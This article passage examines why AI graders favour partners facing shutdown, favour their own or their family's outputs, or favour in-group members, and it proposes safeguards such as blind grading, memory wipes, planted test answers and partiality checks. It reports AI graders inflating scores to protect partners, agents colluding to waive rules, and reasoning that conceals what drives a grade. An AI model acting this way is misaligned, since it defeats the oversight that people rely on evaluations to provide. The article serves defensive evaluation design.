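The replication also tested five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. Larger versions generally protected their partners less, though not at every step up in size, and a better record increased protection only in some of the tests. The smallest version often didn't retrieve its memory of the partner, but a one-sentence reminder raised the share of runs in which it did from about 46% to 99%. Without the reminder, a researcher could have mistaken the failure to retrieve the memory for impartiality.

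More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The published trend is for a different form of resistance, so it may not hold for grading.

### A colleague who would be fired

In the most informative additional test, the researchers kept the shared history the same but replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. The graders hadn't overlooked the change, because a separate model that read their reports almost always identified correctly whether the grader had treated the partner as a person or an AI.

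This helps to narrow down the explanations:

| Explanation | More protection for an AI than for a person? | More protection for a better record? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to other AIs | Yes | Possibly |
| General concern about harm | No | Not necessarily |
| Imitation of human colleagues | No | Yes |
| Hints in the scenario | No | Yes, if the record suggests what to do |
| **Observed** | No significant difference | Yes, in most scenarios |

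The comparison is strong evidence that the main cause isn't a loyalty models show only to AIs. A test of this size could still miss a small extra preference for AIs. A model could also protect AIs out of loyalty and people out of concern, and happen to do so equally often, but that would be quite a coincidence.

**Concern about harm** fits Claude Haiku's objections and the protection of uncooperative partners. On its own, it doesn't explain why a trusted partner gets more protection, since shutdown is the same outcome for all three.

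Imitation explains this more easily, because people often cover for colleagues they like, and language models learn from text that people wrote. The two explanations can both be true, and comparing models with people can't distinguish between them.

The scenario may also have influenced the results. A grader that finds a glowing account of its partner just before deciding the partner's fate could take it as a hint about how the story should go. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, the name of the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI that deceives its makers. Kahn describes earlier Google DeepMind research in which models' attempts to avoid their own shutdown almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the partner study, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language, which removes one possible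 artefact but leaves the others.

Some of the leniency may be unrelated to the partner. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge whether responses were safe. Some prompts added that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being released more widely. The judges had no shared history with the evaluated model, yet all three additions tended to make them more lenient. Leniency after the warning about wider release is hard to explain as protection, since an unsafe model could then harm more people.

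Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of about 3 percentage points across two safety benchmarks. Their tables show about 2.7 points on one and only 0.5 on the other, so the overall effect seems smaller than they state. The shift was largest for borderline responses. In the most extreme case, the share that a judge marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

In Potter and colleagues' design, a fail meant shutdown at every trust score, which separates the effect of the record from the effect of the stakes. Another test could vary both, for instance by telling some graders that a fail leads only to written feedback. If a good record still raised the grades those graders gave, concern about harm would be a poor explanation for the higher grades.

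### Judges that prefer their own answers

A grader can also favour work without any record of its author. Developers often use language models to judge models' answers, and many studies have found that these judges prefer their own. This preference is a bias only if the judge's answer isn't better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Stronger models preferred themselves more, but they were also right more often. Undeserved preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself had got wrong, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

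Such errors may come from a lack of ability rather than self-preference, since a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise another model's correct solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how a judge votes when its own answer is in the contest with how it votes when another model's answer replaces it. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant after this correction.

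The same problem arises with judges that favour models from their own family, meaning the models that one developer released as a series. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of older open models. If a Qwen judge often picks answers from Qwen models, those answers may just be good. The study therefore compared how much support the same answers got from different judges, and no judge graded its own output.

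| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every judge gave extra support to answers from its own model family. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the Yi judge's favouritism made up for this, so the judge would have looked impartial if Awuni and colleagues had only compared its support for different families. Familiarity may partly explain the favouritism. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%.

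### What a label adds

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of them still rated their own higher on average. But the other judges also tended to like those selections. Once Chae and colleagues allowed for quality and for how strict each judge was, the preference vanished. (This main estimate leaves out two judges whose ratings varied little: on every scale, at least 81% of them fell on two neighbouring scores. With these judges included, a preference of 0.18 points remained, though a more flexible analysis of all ten found no significant effect.)

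They then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label, whether or not the label was true. Most judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

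When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. The label clearly affects the judgement, but it does not always raise scores. A trust score in a grader's prompt is a similar label, since it describes the author without changing the work.

### A stingy friend and a generous stranger

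In-group favouritism lies between these cases, because an agent may know only which group a partner belongs to. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents copied their group's habits when dividing points. The paper also tested what happens when those habits conflict with an individual's record. In the table, a positive number means that an agent gave more of its 10 points to the member of its own group than to the outsider, and a negative number means the reverse. Agents gave from their own points, and group labels were hidden when they decided.

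| Model | Each group had favoured its own | The same, but this member had been stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6.0 | +4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | -0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | -5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | -7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | -4.0 |

Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest stayed with their group. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own group, even after seeing everyone else do so, but it did repay the outsider. In stronger models, then, a partner's past behaviour can outweigh a shared group name.

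This supports the idea that a good record has an influence of its own, but sharing points is different from grading. It is fine to repay generosity when the points are yours to give, but a grader, like Project Sid's chef, has a job that specifies what should count.

Group experiments offer little evidence that AIs are generally loyal to each other. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, had 64 agents divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. The agents favoured their own group when the other consisted of agents, but not when the researchers said it consisted of people. However, the agents had nothing to lose by their choices, and group names matter much more in such tasks.

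### Grading without names or history

The simplest remedy is to hide the trust score from the grader. The program can still use the score to decide who gets the next job. If the grader needs some of the history, for instance to check whether B corrected last month's error, the program can supply only that part.

Blind grading also requires removing names, because an agent that remembers a partner will recognise its name. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, giving the candidates new names and hiding their groups reduced favouritism to about zero in 14 of 15 models. New names made no real difference in 11 of them if the group labels stayed visible. A blind grader therefore shouldn't see team names either.

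*K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, shows how much work it takes to hide an agent's identity. Its designers replaced folder names with codes, removed the names of models and companies from the agents' text, and withheld the price per token because it could identify the company. They left the writing style unchanged and treated its effect as something to measure.

Disguising the style of answers only partly stops a judge from favouring its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave judges pairs of answers of which only one was correct. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own style, which should have hidden the author even better, but the judge's preference for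 its own wrong answers grew. Once the styles matched, the judge seems to have picked the answer whose conclusion it agreed with, and hiding the author can't correct a mistaken belief that author and judge share.

Content can also reveal an author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked language models to identify who wrote scientific papers from only their titles and abstracts, choosing from five experts. The models did this better than people, even without clues from style or references. A scientific journal would usually have more than five candidates to consider, but a grader in a company may well have only five colleagues.

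Designers can also hide the consequences from the grader by having it only mark each answer, while ordinary code adds up the marks and applies the threshold. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this would help even with strangers. It helps less if the grader can infer what happens after a fail, and people may have good reasons to tell the grader when a decision is serious.

### Unrelated graders

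A new grader has no history with the agent it grades, but agents that grade each other every week build one up and can return each other's favours. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents that had begun waiving a rule when checking each other's work often continued after the reward for it ended. Replacing one agent did not stop the other from waiving the rule, but wiping both agents' memories did. Rotating graders should therefore include clearing their memories of the agents they grade.

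*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for grading and never using it for the work itself. The grader then never judges its own family's output, but some of the preference may remain because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. A panel of graders from several families reduces the influence of any one family's preferences, but the choice of graders still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

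Using an unrelated grader removes the favouritism towards B, but B's faulty work may still pass because the grader can be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an LLM judge that gave a piece of software 4 out of 5 where a human expert gave it 2. Such judges tend to reward tidy names and helpful comments and to overlook faults that appear only when the program runs.

### Known answers

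When a task has a correct answer, code can compare B's answer with it, so the language model doesn't have to make the decision. This would work for Potter and colleagues' factual questions, but their creative tasks are harder to check this way, as is most work that a company would want an agent to judge.

For such work, a designer can check the grader instead, by mixing in some answers that people have already marked as wrong. Suppose that A passes one wrong answer in ten when it comes from B. The chance that 20 planted answers expose at least one of these favours is

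$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The planted answers must appear to come from B, or A has no reason to favour them. They must also look like ordinary work, since a model may grade more strictly than usual when answers look like part of a test.

The designer can test A for partiality by submitting the same answers to fresh copies of A, once with a trust score of 9.5 and once with 2.1, and comparing how many pass. One wrong pass doesn't prove partiality, because an honest grader also makes mistakes.

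If pass rates are near 50%, a designer needs about 400 gradings with each record to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. That many is practical for a program but not for most human experts, so people can mark the planted answers once and let the program repeat the comparison.

Reading the grader's reasoning is a less reliable check, because an explanation can look entirely proper while the grade depends on something it never mentions. In the replication, a language model classified the reasoning behind Kimi K2.5's misconduct, and in 99% of cases Kimi had noticed the conflict with its instructions and justified what it did. But Gupta and colleagues found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 pieces of reasoning by a DeepSeek model, even though its verdicts had shifted. They searched for a fixed list of phrases, so they may have missed some paraphrases.
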